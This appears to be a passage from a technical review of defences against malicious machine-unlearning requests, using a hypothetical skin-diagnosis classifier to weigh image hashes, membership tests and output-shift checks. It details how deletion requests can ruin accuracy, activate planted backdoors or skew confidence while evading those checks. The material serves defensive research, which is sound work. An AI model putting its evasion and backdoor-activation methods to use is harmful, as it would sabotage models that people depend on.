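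An honest request for 100 CIFAR-10 images left the model with a test accuracy of about 88%. With full access to the model, the attackers reduced test accuracy to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, ten images were enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set by an average of 90.68 percentage points more than an honest request did. On ImageNet, ten images gave erratic results, with an average loss of 31.98 points and a standard deviation of 26.79, while 100 images led to a loss of 96.68 points. The two protective variants did not help, as the largest losses were still around 90 points or more in every test. The attack figures come from the best of many attack settings, so they show what a well-prepared attacker could do.

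An attacker without access to the weights could also do great damage, but the evidence is less consistent. On ImageNet, accuracy on the retain set fell by as much as 94.61 points. For CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues report a maximum drop of 89.6 points in the text but 42.06 in the results table. This attacker also had to learn how each trial version of the request would change the model's loss, which a real service would be unwise to reveal. It is less demanding to prepare the images on a different model. Ten images prepared this way reduced the CIFAR-10 target's retain-set accuracy by an average of 48.36 points, but 100 reduced it by only 3.63.

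On CIFAR-10, some requests greatly reduced accuracy on a class the attackers chose, while accuracy on other classes fell by less than 10 points. For the skin company, such a request might ruin the model's answers for ringworm but leave those for eczema and psoriasis largely intact.

### Six checks on the requested images

Huang and colleagues then asked whether an owner could recognise the altered images before unlearning them. They tested six checks, none of which uses the classifier's output probabilities. Each check compares the requested image with stored information about the training images and rejects it if the distance is too great.

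| Check | What it compares | What the owner must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Average hash | Whether each region of a shrunken image is brighter than the image's average | A short code for each training image |
| Difference hash | Whether each region is brighter than the one next to it | A short code for each training image |
| Perceptual hash | Broad patterns of light and dark, from a frequency transform | A short code for each training image |
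| Wavelet hash | Broad patterns of light and dark, from a wavelet transform | A short code for each training image |
| LPIPS | Visual features extracted by a separate image-recognition network | A list of features for each training image |
| Pixel distance | Brightness values, pixel by pixel | The training images themselves |

Unlike the file hash described in the previous section, an image hash changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly. This tolerance is deliberate because an honest contributor may no longer have the exact file she uploaded. A phone or messaging app may have recompressed the photograph, and a check for an exact match would then reject her request.

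To represent honest requesters, Huang and colleagues resaved 100 CIFAR-10 images as JPEGs at various quality settings, then measured how well each check separated these copies from the attackers' images. When the attackers could change the images without limit, most AUROC values exceeded 0.7 and LPIPS did very well. When the attackers kept their changes small, the attack was slightly less effective, but most of the checks failed, with AUROC often well below 0.5, and LPIPS became the worst check. Pixel distance also failed, even though it requires the owner to keep every training image.

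An AUROC below 0.5 means the malicious images were usually closer to their originals than the honest copies were. Suppose three honest JPEG copies lie at distances 4, 6 and 9 from their originals and three malicious images lie at 2, 3 and 5. The malicious image is further away in only one of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 1/9, or about 0.11. The owner must allow distances up to 9 to accept all three honest requests, which means accepting all three attacks as well. Stopping every attack would require rejecting anything at distance 2 or more, including all the honest requests.

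If the owner reversed the rule and rejected images that are suspiciously close to an original without being identical, attackers could change their images slightly more, until their distances from the originals matched those of ordinary JPEG copies. Lower JPEG quality makes such attacks harder to detect because the check has to tolerate larger differences.

Huang and colleagues propose a better procedure for owners who still have the training data. The owner finds the stored image closest to the one in the request and unlearns that one instead. An altered image in the request never reaches the unlearning algorithm, so it can't do harm, and an honest contributor who submits a compressed copy still gets her photograph deleted. A black-box defender can't do this but can recommend it to the owner.

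The attacker can still choose which genuine images to name. Huang and colleagues tested the effect of this choice by drawing 3,000 random sets of genuine CIFAR-10 training images for each request size and applying gradient ascent. With ten images, the error rate on the retain set was 3.8% after a normal request and 30.9% after the most harmful selection. The selection also slightly affected full retraining, more so for large requests.

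### Would the model's confidence have revealed the altered images?

Huang and colleagues did not report the model's confidence on the altered images, but the way gradient ascent works gives some reason to check it. With cross-entropy loss, one factor in the gradient is the difference between the output probabilities and the label, written as 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others.

If the model returns 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 for a photograph labelled eczema, the difference between its output and the label (1, 0, 0) is (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01), which has a length of about 0.024. If it returns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the difference is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1), with a length of about 0.51. All else being equal, the uncertain photograph would change the parameters about 21 times as much.

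In these experiments, gradient ascent took a single step for any request of up to 100 images. An attacker who has to ruin the model in one step would gain from images on which the model is unsure or wrong, and either would show up in the confidence for the labelled class. The signal isn't guaranteed, because the gradient also depends on the image, and a photograph with high confidence could still do harm. Hu and colleagues' over-unlearning attack, described earlier, deliberately uses altered samples whose labels match the model's predictions. (Filters that measure the gradient itself need more than black-box access and come later.)

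The model's confidence in altered images is thus a plausible signal, but no one has published a test of it. In a fairly simple test, researchers could query the original model on the honest JPEG copies and the malicious images from *Unlearn and Burn*, then calculate the AUROC for impurity and for confidence in the labelled class. Heavy JPEG compression probably lowers confidence too, which would make the honest copies a demanding comparison.

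### Membership inference as a request filter

A black-box defender could instead use membership inference to test whether the requested samples were in the training data. This usually relies on the model being more confident about samples it was trained on. Unlearning researchers mostly apply the test after deletion. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, describes studies that count a sample as successfully unlearned if the test then classifies it as a non-member. To screen requests, a defender would run the test before deletion and check that it classifies the samples as members.

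Huang and colleagues did not include membership inference among their six checks, but a simple version would achieve little, judging by their accuracy figures. After an honest deletion of 100 images, their CIFAR-10 model correctly labelled about 99% of the retain set and 88% of the test images. A filter that accepted a sample as genuine whenever the model labelled it correctly would therefore accept nearly all real training images, but also about 88% of images the model was not trained on.

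Tests that use the exact confidence can do better, but *SMS* (2025) notes that membership inference usually gives only a rough prediction because training sets and other sets contain similar samples. Near-copies are the extreme case. If an attacker changes a training photograph so slightly that the model returns almost the same probabilities, a test based only on those probabilities will give almost the same result and classify the altered photograph as a member.

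The exact file in the honest contributor's JPEG copy was not in the training data either, yet the company should accept it. Even a perfect membership test would reject it along with the attacker's images. The defender needs to know whether unlearning this version of the photograph would do harm, and a membership test can't determine that.

A membership check does not help against planted camouflage, because those samples were in the training data. Recent attacks deliberately request deletion of only such samples. *BadFU* (2025) targets federated learning, in which participants train a shared model without pooling their data, and its attacker submits for deletion only samples that were used in the training. Zhao and colleagues likewise restrict their attacker to deleting images that the attacker contributed.

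Results from Zhao and colleagues also suggest how much this restriction weakens an attack. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) introduced an attack that strengthens a weak backdoor by having the owner unlearn unaltered images, and it argues that filtering requests is of limited use when the data in them is legitimate. The original attack could request the deletion of images outside the training data. Zhao and colleagues adapted it to CIFAR-10 with sharded retraining. After the deletion, the trigger worked 83.49% of the time in the original form and 76.73% when every deleted image had to come from the training data, so a perfect membership check would have made little difference.

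A crude membership test might still flag BAU's request, but for the wrong reason. The model has low confidence on BAU's camouflage images, which the test could misread as a sign that they were not in the training data. The owner would then check the training records, find the images there and approve the deletion.

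## What does the change in confidence after deletion reveal?

After the skin company carries out a deletion, even if only on a copy of its model, a defender can query the old and new models with the same photographs and measure how much the probabilities change. Researchers have used this output shift to work out which records a provider deleted, but not to separate malicious requests from honest ones. Zhang and colleagues' detectors use the outputs of one model at a time, and the checks in *Unlearn and Burn* compare images, so neither uses the shift.

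### Three ways to measure the shift

Suppose a photograph labelled eczema gets probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03 for eczema, psoriasis and ringworm before the deletion, and 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 after it. The simplest measure is the change in the labelled class's confidence:

Δ(x, y) = p_after(x)_y − p_before(x)_y = 0.60 − 0.90 = −0.30

The sign shows whether the model became more or less confident, but the number doesn't show where the lost 0.30 went.

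Euclidean distance treats the two outputs as points in space and measures the straight line between them:

d(x) = √(0.30² + 0.23² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.38

The Euclidean distance between the confidence scores before and after deletion can be calculated without a label. It is larger when one class gains all the confidence another loses than when several classes share it. If eczema loses 0.30 and psoriasis gains all of it, the distance is 0.42. If psoriasis and ringworm each gain 0.15, the distance is 0.37. A backdoor should push outputs towards a single class and so produce the larger distance, though the difference is small.

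The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities as ratios:

KL = Σ p_before ln(p_before / p_after)
= 0.90 ln(0.90/0.60) + 0.07 ln(0.07/0.30) + 0.03 ln(0.03/0.10) ≈ 0.23 nats

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. Swapping "before" and "after" changes the result to 0.31 nats, so a defender has to choose the order in advance. The KL divergence also has no upper limit, whereas the Euclidean distance can't exceed √2. A photograph whose eczema probability drops from 0.90 to 0.001 scores about 6 nats, enough to dominate the average for a whole request.

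### What researchers have inferred from two models' outputs

In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked whether an outsider who can query a model before and after a deletion can tell that a particular record was deleted. Their attacker trains stand-in models on similar data, deletes random records, retrains, and collects the outputs from before and after. The attacker uses these outputs to train a small classifier to distinguish deleted records from records that were never in the training data. The table compares the classifier's AUROC with that of ordinary membership inference, which uses only the model from before the deletion. Each target model had 5,000 training records, one of which was deleted.

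| Target model and data | Old outputs only | Old and new outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, income records | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Logistic regression, Insta-NY (nine classes) | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Small neural network, MNIST | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.630 | 0.881 |

For the logistic regression model, Euclidean distance alone gave an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.97. For ResNet50, a large image network, it gave only 0.52 to 0.57, probably because retraining a large network changes its outputs on every image, which hides the effect of losing one. The attacker did better on ResNet50 with both full sets of probabilities. On MNIST, even the full outputs revealed almost nothing, presumably because thousands of similar digits remained. For an image classifier like the skin company's, the distance on a single photograph may therefore be a weak signal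 even of whether someone deleted it.

Deleting more records at once weakened the signal further. Deleting ten of the 5,000 records together lowered the AUROC for logistic regression from 0.972 to 0.842. SISA with five shards also weakened the attack, as expected when the provider averages the sub-models' probabilities.

In tests on decision trees and logistic regression, the attack still reached 0.90 to 0.95 when the provider returned only the top class and its confidence, but it was close to guessing when the provider returned only the label. A provider that hides all but the top score therefore leaves most of this signal available to outside auditors and privacy attackers.

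All the deletions in these tests were random, and none were malicious. A high score meant that a record had been deleted, which the skin company already knows when it looks at a request.

In *Dual-View Inference Attack*, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the records that remain after a deletion. An attacker requests the deletion of 5% of the training data, then uses the models from before and after the deletion to find out which other images are in the training set. The attack relies on both models being confident about the retained images, which they were trained on, while confidence on unseen images varies more between the two.

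The attacker measures Δ, the change in the labelled class's confidence, on stand-in models. Because Δ lies between −1 and 1 and a bell curve has no ends, the attacker first stretches it with

φ(Δ) = ln((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ))

and then fits one bell curve to retained images and another to unseen ones. Each new image goes to whichever curve makes its value more likely. On CIFAR-10 this classified 91% and 94% of images correctly for two network designs, compared with 82% and 84% using the old model's confidence alone. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, it achieved 82% for both designs, compared with 69% and 70%. Half the test images were retained ones, so guessing would have scored 50%.

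Xue and colleagues describe the benefit of the second model in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The same idea gives a condition for detecting malice. Let H be whether a request is malicious. The extra information from the new outputs is

I(H; p_before, p_after) − I(H; p_before) = I(H; p_after | p_before)

Outputs after the deletion add information about malice only if malicious and benign requests that looked alike beforehand tend to produce different outputs afterward. Xue and colleagues showed that these outputs add information about membership. Their experiments don't test whether the same is true for malice, because every deletion in them served the same purpose.

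Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, assume that the provider overwrites the old model, so the attacker sees only the new one. The provider has deleted a whole class, and the attacker wants to know which. For each class, the attacker uses black-box access to search for an artificial image that gets the highest possible probability for that class. The search should reach a lower probability for the deleted class.

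Zheng and colleagues use two rules to identify the deleted class. The threshold rule flags a class if its highest probability is well below the average for all classes. The entropy rule divides the outputs into two groups and flags the group with the higher entropy, −Σ p ln p, which rises as the model spreads its probability more evenly.

Across four datasets and five unlearning methods, the black-box attack judged about 78% of classes correctly with the threshold rule and 77% with the entropy rule. Zheng and colleagues compare this with a guessing rate of 50%, but each dataset has ten classes and the provider deleted one, so always answering "kept" would score 90%. The attack may still carry information, since a method that always flagged the deleted class plus two others would score only 80%, but the averages don't show whether it does. When the provider deleted three classes, the attack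 scored 74% to 76%, against 70% for always answering "kept". With access to the model's gradients, both rules scored over 98% for a single deleted class, so deletion does change the model detectably, but the evidence that outputs alone reveal it is weak.

### Large shifts after honest deletions

An honest deletion request can change confidence a lot, especially if the model had memorised the deleted sample. Suppose one contributor's eczema looks like psoriasis. The old model may give her photograph 0.97 for eczema only because it trained on that photograph with that label. After exact retraining without the photograph, the new model may give 0.30. Her request is what the law is meant to allow, and the shift is larger than in the worked example above.

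Deleting images often changes their predicted labels, even when no one is trying to damage the model. In experiments by Xue and colleagues, the original models correctly classified all the images to be deleted. After being retrained without those images, the models classified between 59% and 89% of them correctly, depending on the dataset and network, so the predicted label changed for between 11% and 41% of the deleted images.

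Predictions on unseen images also changed. On CIFAR-10, one network's accuracy on validation images fell from 81.28% to 67.12% after retraining without 5% of the data. Removing so little data would not normally lower accuracy by 14 percentage points, so some of the drop may come from how the retraining went. A defender would see only the drop and would have good reason to suspect an attack.

The drop in accuracy also depends on the unlearning method. With the other CIFAR-10 network, retraining after an honest request left accuracy at 73.28% on the deleted images and 78.58% on unseen ones. For the same request, gradient ascent, which takes less computation, left it at 60.40% and 76.01%. The gap between deleted and unseen images was therefore about 5 percentage points with retraining and about 16 with gradient ascent.

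Deleting a whole class has the largest effect. When Zheng and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 model without one class, its accuracy on that class fell from 72.84% to 0.08%, while its accuracy on the others rose slightly. An attack aimed at one class could look similar. The defender's best clue would be the size of the request, because an honest request to delete a class covers all its images, whereas the class-specific attack in *Unlearn and Burn* ruins accuracy on a class with a small forget set.

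### Movement when nobody has asked for a deletion

Models also change during ordinary maintenance. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, measured how much of an apparent deletion effect such changes could produce. They worked with small language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 records, then retrained it without 200 of them, and used the resulting rise in loss on those 200 as the unit of measurement:

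targeted shift = (L_new − L_old) / (L_retrained − L_old)

L is the average loss on the 200 records. A value of 0 means the loss did not change, and 1 means it changed as much as it does under exact retraining. With cross-entropy loss, a fall in the labelled class's confidence from 0.90 to 0.60 raises a record's loss from 0.11 to 0.51.

Gulati and Wunder then made two kinds of model changes that delete no data. A null refit repeats the original training on the same data with different random choices. A routine update continues training on 200 new records. The table shows the average targeted shifts for two collections of text.

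| Change to the model | Deletes records? | ArxivMIA (paper abstracts) | BookMIA (book extracts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null refit | No | 0.001 | −0.008 |
| Routine update | No | 0.132 | 0.063 |
| Exact retraining | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Exact retraining, then routine update | Yes | 0.911 | 0.947 |

The change in confidence from a routine update was 6% to 13% as large as the change from a real deletion. If the skin company adds new photographs in the same release in which it deletes forty old ones, the defender will measure the combined effect.

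The near-zero result for refits is reassuring only if the defender averages signed changes. If a refit raises confidence in eczema by 0.10 on one photograph and lowers it by 0.10 on another, with psoriasis making up the difference each time, the average change is zero. The Euclidean distance is 0.14 for each photograph, and because distances can't cancel, their average is also 0.14. A defender who uses distances therefore needs to measure refits separately.

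With exact retraining, the change in loss separated deleted records from retained ones almost perfectly (AUROC above 0.99). Gulati and Wunder calculate that if only one record in 101 had been deleted, between 37% and 79% of the records flagged by their two best detectors would actually have been deleted. Every deletion in the study was benign, so these results don't show whether the detectors can distinguish malicious deletions from benign ones.

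In their tests of approximate unlearning, a defender who expected every honest deletion to resemble retraining would also have raised a false alarm each time. On the abstracts, each method had to make the deleted records hard to distinguish from records never used in fine-tuning, move them at least half as far as retraining does, and leave the rest of the model largely intact. None of the three methods met all the conditions in any tested setting. Some settings of a gradient-ascent method hid the deleted records well but raised perplexity on the retained text at least twelvefold. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and a higher value means worse predictions.

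### Honest requesters and clustered deletions

To judge whether a shift in confidence is unusual, a defender needs to know the range of shifts that honest requests cause. The easiest way to estimate that range is to delete random samples, but Cianfarani and Cohen give a simple model in which this method fails badly.

In their model, the data falls into groups, and all samples in a group share one label. The classifier memorises the label of every group it has seen and guesses on the rest. One sample is enough to supply a group's label, so deletion has no effect until the group's last sample is removed, after which the classifier has to guess on the whole group.

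Suppose the skin company has 10,000 photographs, and three of them, all from one contributor, show a rare form of psoriasis. If 40 photographs are picked at random, the chance that all three are among them is about 6 in 100 million. A defender could run thousands of random deletions without ever removing all three. When the contributor withdraws her 40 photographs, all three are deleted. If the probe set included that form of psoriasis, the resulting change in confidence would exceed any threshold based on random deletions.

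Coordination among requesters can make the effect stronger. Cianfarani and Cohen consider two groups that each make up half the population and about half the N training samples, where requesters may delete N/2 samples. Removing a whole group raises the error rate by 1/4, because the classifier then guesses on half the population and is wrong half the time. Each group has a roughly even chance of being small enough to remove. Requesters who know the group sizes choose the smaller group and succeed with probability 3/4, while those who don't must guess and succeed with probability 1/2. The expected rise in error is therefore 3/16 with coordination and 1/8 without it, a ratio of 1.5. Watching the model between deletions gives requesters who act alone a smaller proven advantage, about 6% in the best example found.

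These calculations assume requesters who want to do as much damage as possible. They show how far requests of the same size can differ, but not how honest people behave. The argument that real requests are not random relies on examples such as the authors' guild described earlier, and a defender would still need records of real requests to know what is normal.

### A test against benign deletions

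Put together, these findings suggest the following test. It uses standard statistical reasoning, and the example numbers are invented.

1. Before the deletion, choose a probe set and save the old model's outputs on it. Include the forty requested photographs, other photographs of the same condition, and photographs of the other conditions. (Choosing probes for an unknown trigger is harder, and the next section deals with it.)
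2. Carry out the deletion on a copy of the model and calculate the average Euclidean distance for each of these three groups. Keep the signed change in labelled confidence as well, to show the direction.
3. Starting from the same old model, carry out 99 benign deletions of forty photographs each with the same unlearning method, and measure the same shifts. Some should remove everything from one contributor, some a rare condition, and some a group of patients from one clinic. For each deletion, the requested group in the probe set consists of the photographs it removes. Add the same routine updates that accompany the real deletion.
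4. Flag the request if its shift is larger than all 99 benign ones.

If the request is honest and of the same kind as the comparison deletions, its shift is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the false alarm rate is 1%. More generally, if b of m benign deletions produce a shift at least as large, the defender can report a p-value of (b + 1)/(m + 1). For example, if three of 99 benign deletions produce larger shifts, the p-value is 0.04.

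Applying the rule to all three groups of photographs gives a benign request three chances to trigger an alarm, so the overall false-alarm rate could reach 3%. To keep it at 1%, the defender could run 299 benign deletions and flag a request only if its shift in at least one group is larger than all the benign shifts in that group.

The guarantee depends on the comparison deletions resembling the real request. Gulati and Wunder had a similar problem with book extracts. Their membership test gave an AUROC of 0.257 for a model retrained without the deleted records, although it should have been close to 0.5. The "unseen" extracts used for comparison came from different books. When they replaced these with unused extracts from the same pool as the deleted ones, the AUROC rose to 0.523. A skin company that compares a request from a children's hospital with deletions by adult contributors could make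 the same mistake.

A black-box defender can't carry out the benign deletions. The owner would have to run them and share the outputs, and with exact retraining, that means retraining the model 99 times. Using archived outputs from earlier honest deletions would take less compute, but the model and the mix of requests will have changed since then.

A defender with similar data and enough computing power could also train stand-in models. Chen and colleagues' results give some support for this. In one test, the attacker trained the stand-ins on CIFAR-10, while the target used a different network design and was trained on STL10, another collection of photographs. The AUROC was 0.68 or 0.81, depending on the stand-ins' design, compared with 0.72 and 0.88 when the stand-ins and the target shared both CIFAR-10 and the same design. But that attacker only had to recognise deleted images. To set a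 threshold, a defender needs stand-ins that reproduce the size of the shifts, which is harder.

Even a well-calibrated test controls only the false alarm rate. Its detection rate depends on how far each attack moves the outputs beyond the benign range, and measuring that requires running the attacks. An attacker who knows the range can try to stay inside it.

### An attack on confidence itself

The change in confidence after deletion should be most useful for detecting attacks meant to change confidence. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed in *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* that an attacker can choose genuine training samples for deletion so that the model becomes overconfident or underconfident on chosen images while its predicted labels stay the same. For example, a clinic might send every case below 0.80 confidence to a dermatologist. An attacker who lowered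 the model's confidence in correct answers to 0.60 would flood the dermatologist with easy cases, and one who raised its confidence in wrong answers to 0.95 would keep cases that need her attention from reaching her.

Qian and colleagues measured the damage mainly by expected calibration error. To calculate it, one sorts predictions into bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its band. If a model gives 100 photographs a confidence of 0.90 and gets 90 right, the error is zero. If an attack lowers the confidence to 0.60 without changing any labels, the model still gets 90 right, but the error is 0.30.

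| Dataset | Before deletion | After random deletion | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.338 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.204 | 0.209 | 0.431 |

These figures are for the model's ordinary output probabilities. Recalibrating the probabilities with isotonic regression reduced the effect but did not remove it. On CIFAR-10, the attack still raised the error from 0.096 to 0.206.

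Theory also suggests that random deletions should have little effect on confidence. Qian and colleagues give a result for logistic regression in which overconfidence is roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the number of training samples, when that ratio is small. Deleting 5% of the samples at random increases the ratio by about 5%, so overconfidence of 0.100 would become about 0.105.

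A defender who compared only labels would miss the attack. One who checked only the new model's probabilities might miss it too, because the attackers also try to make the altered outputs resemble those for typical images with the same predicted label. But they can't hide the change from a defender who saved the old outputs for the targeted images, because the attack aims to change confidence by a large amount.

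Nobody seems to have tested whether the shift in a model's outputs after deletion can reveal a malicious request. Qian and colleagues found that their attack remained effective against two defences, adversarial training and adversarial poisoning, which change how the model trains so that it better withstands manipulated data. They did not test a check on the output shift, and the privacy studies above did not include their attack.

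The contrast with random deletion probably makes detection look easier than it would be. Calibration error is an average, so it can stay at 0.100 while confidence rises on some images and falls on others. The attackers also chose their deletions from training samples close to the targeted images, so a defender is more likely to see the change on probe images similar to those in the request. But honest contributors with a rare condition would also remove a cluster of similar photographs, which might well lower confidence on similar cases. A proper test would compare the attack with honest deletions of equally close neighbours and report the AUROC of the output shift on individual requests.

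## Are there attacks that output probabilities cannot reveal?

A calibrated test of the output shift can detect an attack only if the attack changes outputs that the defender checks, in a way that honest deletions rarely do. Some attacks may not meet these conditions, because the requester's intent leaves no trace in the model and because the probe set may contain none of the inputs that the attack affects.

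### Identical forget sets

Suppose two people could each ask the skin company to delete the same forty photographs from the same model. One wants privacy and the other wants to damage the classifier. The company applies its unlearning procedure to the training data D, the current model M and the forget set F. None of these depends on why the person sent the request, so the new model has the same distribution in both cases:

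P(new model | D, M, F, malicious) = P(new model | D, M, F, benign)

The output probabilities depend only on the models and the probe images, so they also have the same distribution in both cases. If a detector flags 30% of runs when the attacker submits F, it also flags 30% when the honest person does. On such requests, its detection rate always equals its false alarm rate, and its AUROC is 0.5.

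This holds for both exact and approximate unlearning. Training is random, so a detector might flag the attacker's run and pass the honest one, but only by chance.

An honest person could plausibly send a harmful forget set. In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang and colleagues drew genuine training images at random to find the ten-image set that raised the error rate to 30.9%. A contributor could happen to hold those same ten images. The defender would see the damage but could not tell whether anyone had intended it.

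An honest request to remove planted images is harder to imagine, but possible. A contributor might copy pictures from a website without knowing that someone had tampered with them, and later ask for their removal. Her request would activate the backdoor just as an attacker's would.

An honest request can also strengthen a backdoor that someone else planted. Zhao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on backdoor images without camouflage. When they then used a form of gradient ascent to remove 250 random clean images, the trigger's success rate rose from 60.72% to 83.64%. A detector that looks for harm should flag that deletion, even though the requester did nothing wrong.

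### What the argument leaves open

The argument compares requests with the same forget set, but attackers and honest people often submit different forget sets. Suppose the outputs reveal only which of three kinds of forget set a request contains. The shares below are invented.

| Kind of forget set | Share of honest requests | Share of malicious requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix of photographs | 90% | 40% |
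| Cluster of similar photographs | 9% | 30% |
| Photographs whose outputs resemble those of camouflage | 1% | 30% |

A detector that flags only the camouflage-like requests catches 30% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1%. If it flags clusters as well, it catches 60% with a false alarm rate of 10%. To catch the remaining attacks, it would have to flag ordinary mixes, which make up 90% of honest requests.

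The detection rate here can exceed the false alarm rate by at most 50 percentage points. This limit is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two columns. An attacker can lower the limit by sending ordinary-looking forget sets more often, if those sets still do enough damage.

A black-box defender doesn't know what the retain set contains, but outputs can also reveal something about it. If confidence on the deleted photographs swings towards a single class, the retain set may still contain poisoned images. This swing is evidence of a backdoor, regardless of who planted it.

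Output probabilities do not reveal the privacy attack in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*. The paper proposes a security definition that limits what a deletion may reveal about the remaining records, and shows that services such as summation and statistical learning can meet it. The definition restricts what the service releases, so the service does not have to determine whether a requester is malicious.

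*How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak, 2025) proposes a way to repair damaged models that also works when the owner doesn't know the intent behind a deletion request. The owner holds back some training samples as spares. After a deletion, the owner trains the model on the spare most similar to the deleted sample, if the two are similar enough. The method's effectiveness varied in the paper's experiments, and a black-box defender cannot use it because it involves training.

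They also note that in a large service, malicious requests will arrive mixed with honest ones. They leave it to future research to determine whether the honest deletions add to the damage or stabilise the model. Either way, a defender who compares outputs before and after a whole batch can't tell which request caused a change.

### How many random probes would find a rare change?

Suppose an attack changes the outputs on a share m of inputs, and the defender queries both models on N inputs drawn independently at random. Each probe misses with probability 1 − m, so the chance of at least one hit is

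P(hit) = 1 − (1 − m)^N

If m is one in 100,000, then 10,000 probes have about a 10% chance of including an affected input. For a 95% chance, the defender needs N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − m) probes. This is close to 3/m when m is small, so the defender needs about 300,000 probes here.

| Share of inputs affected | Chance of a hit with 10,000 probes | Probes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Practically 100% | 29 |
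| 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | About 300,000 |

An attack that ruins one of ten equally common classes belongs in the top row, so a small probe set would expose it.

Finding 300,000 suitable photographs of skin conditions would be harder than sending them to two models. Sending them would take 600,000 queries, which is 100 minutes at 100 queries a second.

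The defender also has to distinguish the attack's effects from those of ordinary retraining. Among 300,000 probes, the attack would affect an average of three. If ordinary retraining shifts one photograph in 10,000 by the same amount, about 30 others would look just as suspicious. The defender would need another clue, such as all three affected photographs moving to the same class.

The value of m also depends on where the probes come from. Ordinary photographs don't contain a backdoor's trigger, so m is practically zero for them, and adding more photographs would not help. Yet every picture the attacker later submits with the trigger is an affected input. A poisoning attack on one chosen picture is just as hard to find with random probes.

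### Probing near the forget set

A defender is much more likely to find affected inputs if they resemble the ones in the unlearning request. If the attack changes the outputs on 1 in 20 photographs similar to the forget set, testing 59 such photographs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that is affected. When the camouflage samples carry the trigger, as in *UBA-Inf*, the photographs in the request should also be affected.

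Results will depend on how the defender measures similarity. Jasiorski and colleagues chose their spare samples by comparing either raw pixels or features extracted by a network. Two photographs of the same rash under different lighting could be far apart in pixels but close in features. A black-box defender can't read the target model's features but could use those of a public image-recognition network.

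Probing inputs similar to the forget set fails when the attack changes predictions on unrelated inputs. A defender could hedge by splitting 10,000 probes evenly between similar and random photographs. If the attack affects one photograph in 100,000, the random half has a 4.9% chance of including an affected one, compared with 9.5% if all 10,000 probes were random. Splitting the probes therefore loses little, because a random search was unlikely to succeed anyway.

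### Attacks with unaltered forget sets

In the attack described in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, the attacker plants triggered images in the training data but requests the deletion of clean images, none of which belong to the trigger's target class. Querying the models on the forget set would therefore not test the trigger.

Across four datasets, the trigger worked on 26.5% to 28.3% of images before the deletion. Afterwards it worked on 47.6% to 94.2%, depending on the dataset and which of five unlearning methods the owner used. On CIFAR-10, the Fisher Forgetting method raised the trigger's success rate from 28.3% to 92.7%, while accuracy on the retain set fell only from 70.8% to 70.2%.

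The paper also reports the same kind of deletion on models without a backdoor. After Fisher Forgetting on CIFAR-10, both the clean and the backdoored model misclassified every image in the forget set, so a defender who compared predicted labels on those images would have seen no difference. The paper calls the two sets of results comparable overall, but some differ a lot. After gradient ascent on CIFAR-10, the backdoored model correctly labelled 4.4% of the forget set and the clean model 39.5%. The paper does not test whether a defender could use that gap.

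The paper does state a belief that no defence can fully prevent an attack whose forget set is unaltered. The experiments don't establish this, because they tested only three defences against backdoors planted during training. On CIFAR-10, with Fisher Forgetting, the trigger still worked on 87.7% of images with one defence and 88.6% with another. The third, I-BAU, makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its inputs and reduced the trigger's success rate to 59.4%. A black-box defender can't use I-BAU, because it modifies the model, but the result shows that a partial defence is possible. A detector that caught most but not all of these attacks would also be useful.

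In Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the attack worked less well with gradient ascent. The trigger's success rate rose only from 22.84% to 41.65%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 87.95% to 70.66%. A defender would notice that 17-point drop even without knowing its cause.

With sharded retraining, however, clean accuracy fell only from 90.01% to 89.84%, even though the attack was far more successful. The defender therefore had a smaller drop to detect with the better unlearning method.

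### The clean-label attack and the STRIP test

The same pattern appears on CIFAR-10 with Zhao and colleagues' own clean-label attack from July 2026, in which the planted images keep their correct labels. PUMA is an approximate unlearning method that reweights the remaining data to make up for what it removes.

| Unlearning method | Trigger success before | Trigger success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
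|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharded retraining | 8.91% | 89.01% | 91.39% | 90.82% |
| PUMA | 13.74% | 86.99% | 93.38% | 80.77% |
| Gradient ascent | 12.67% | 87.87% | 93.35% | 83.24% |

On ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the trigger worked on 10.67% to 14.35% of images before the deletion and on 80.30% to 82.13% after it.

Clean accuracy falls after the two approximate methods, but this is an ambiguous warning sign because gradient ascent also lowers accuracy when there is no attack. As a control, Zhao and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove the same number of random clean images from a clean model, and accuracy fell by 7.4 percentage points, from 93.68% to 86.29%. Removing the camouflage from the backdoored model lowered it by 10.1 points.

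In another control, they applied the update to the unaltered originals of the camouflage images. Accuracy fell by 6.5 points, and the trigger's success rate reached only 36.78%. The strong activation therefore came from removing the camouflage, not just from general damage to the model.

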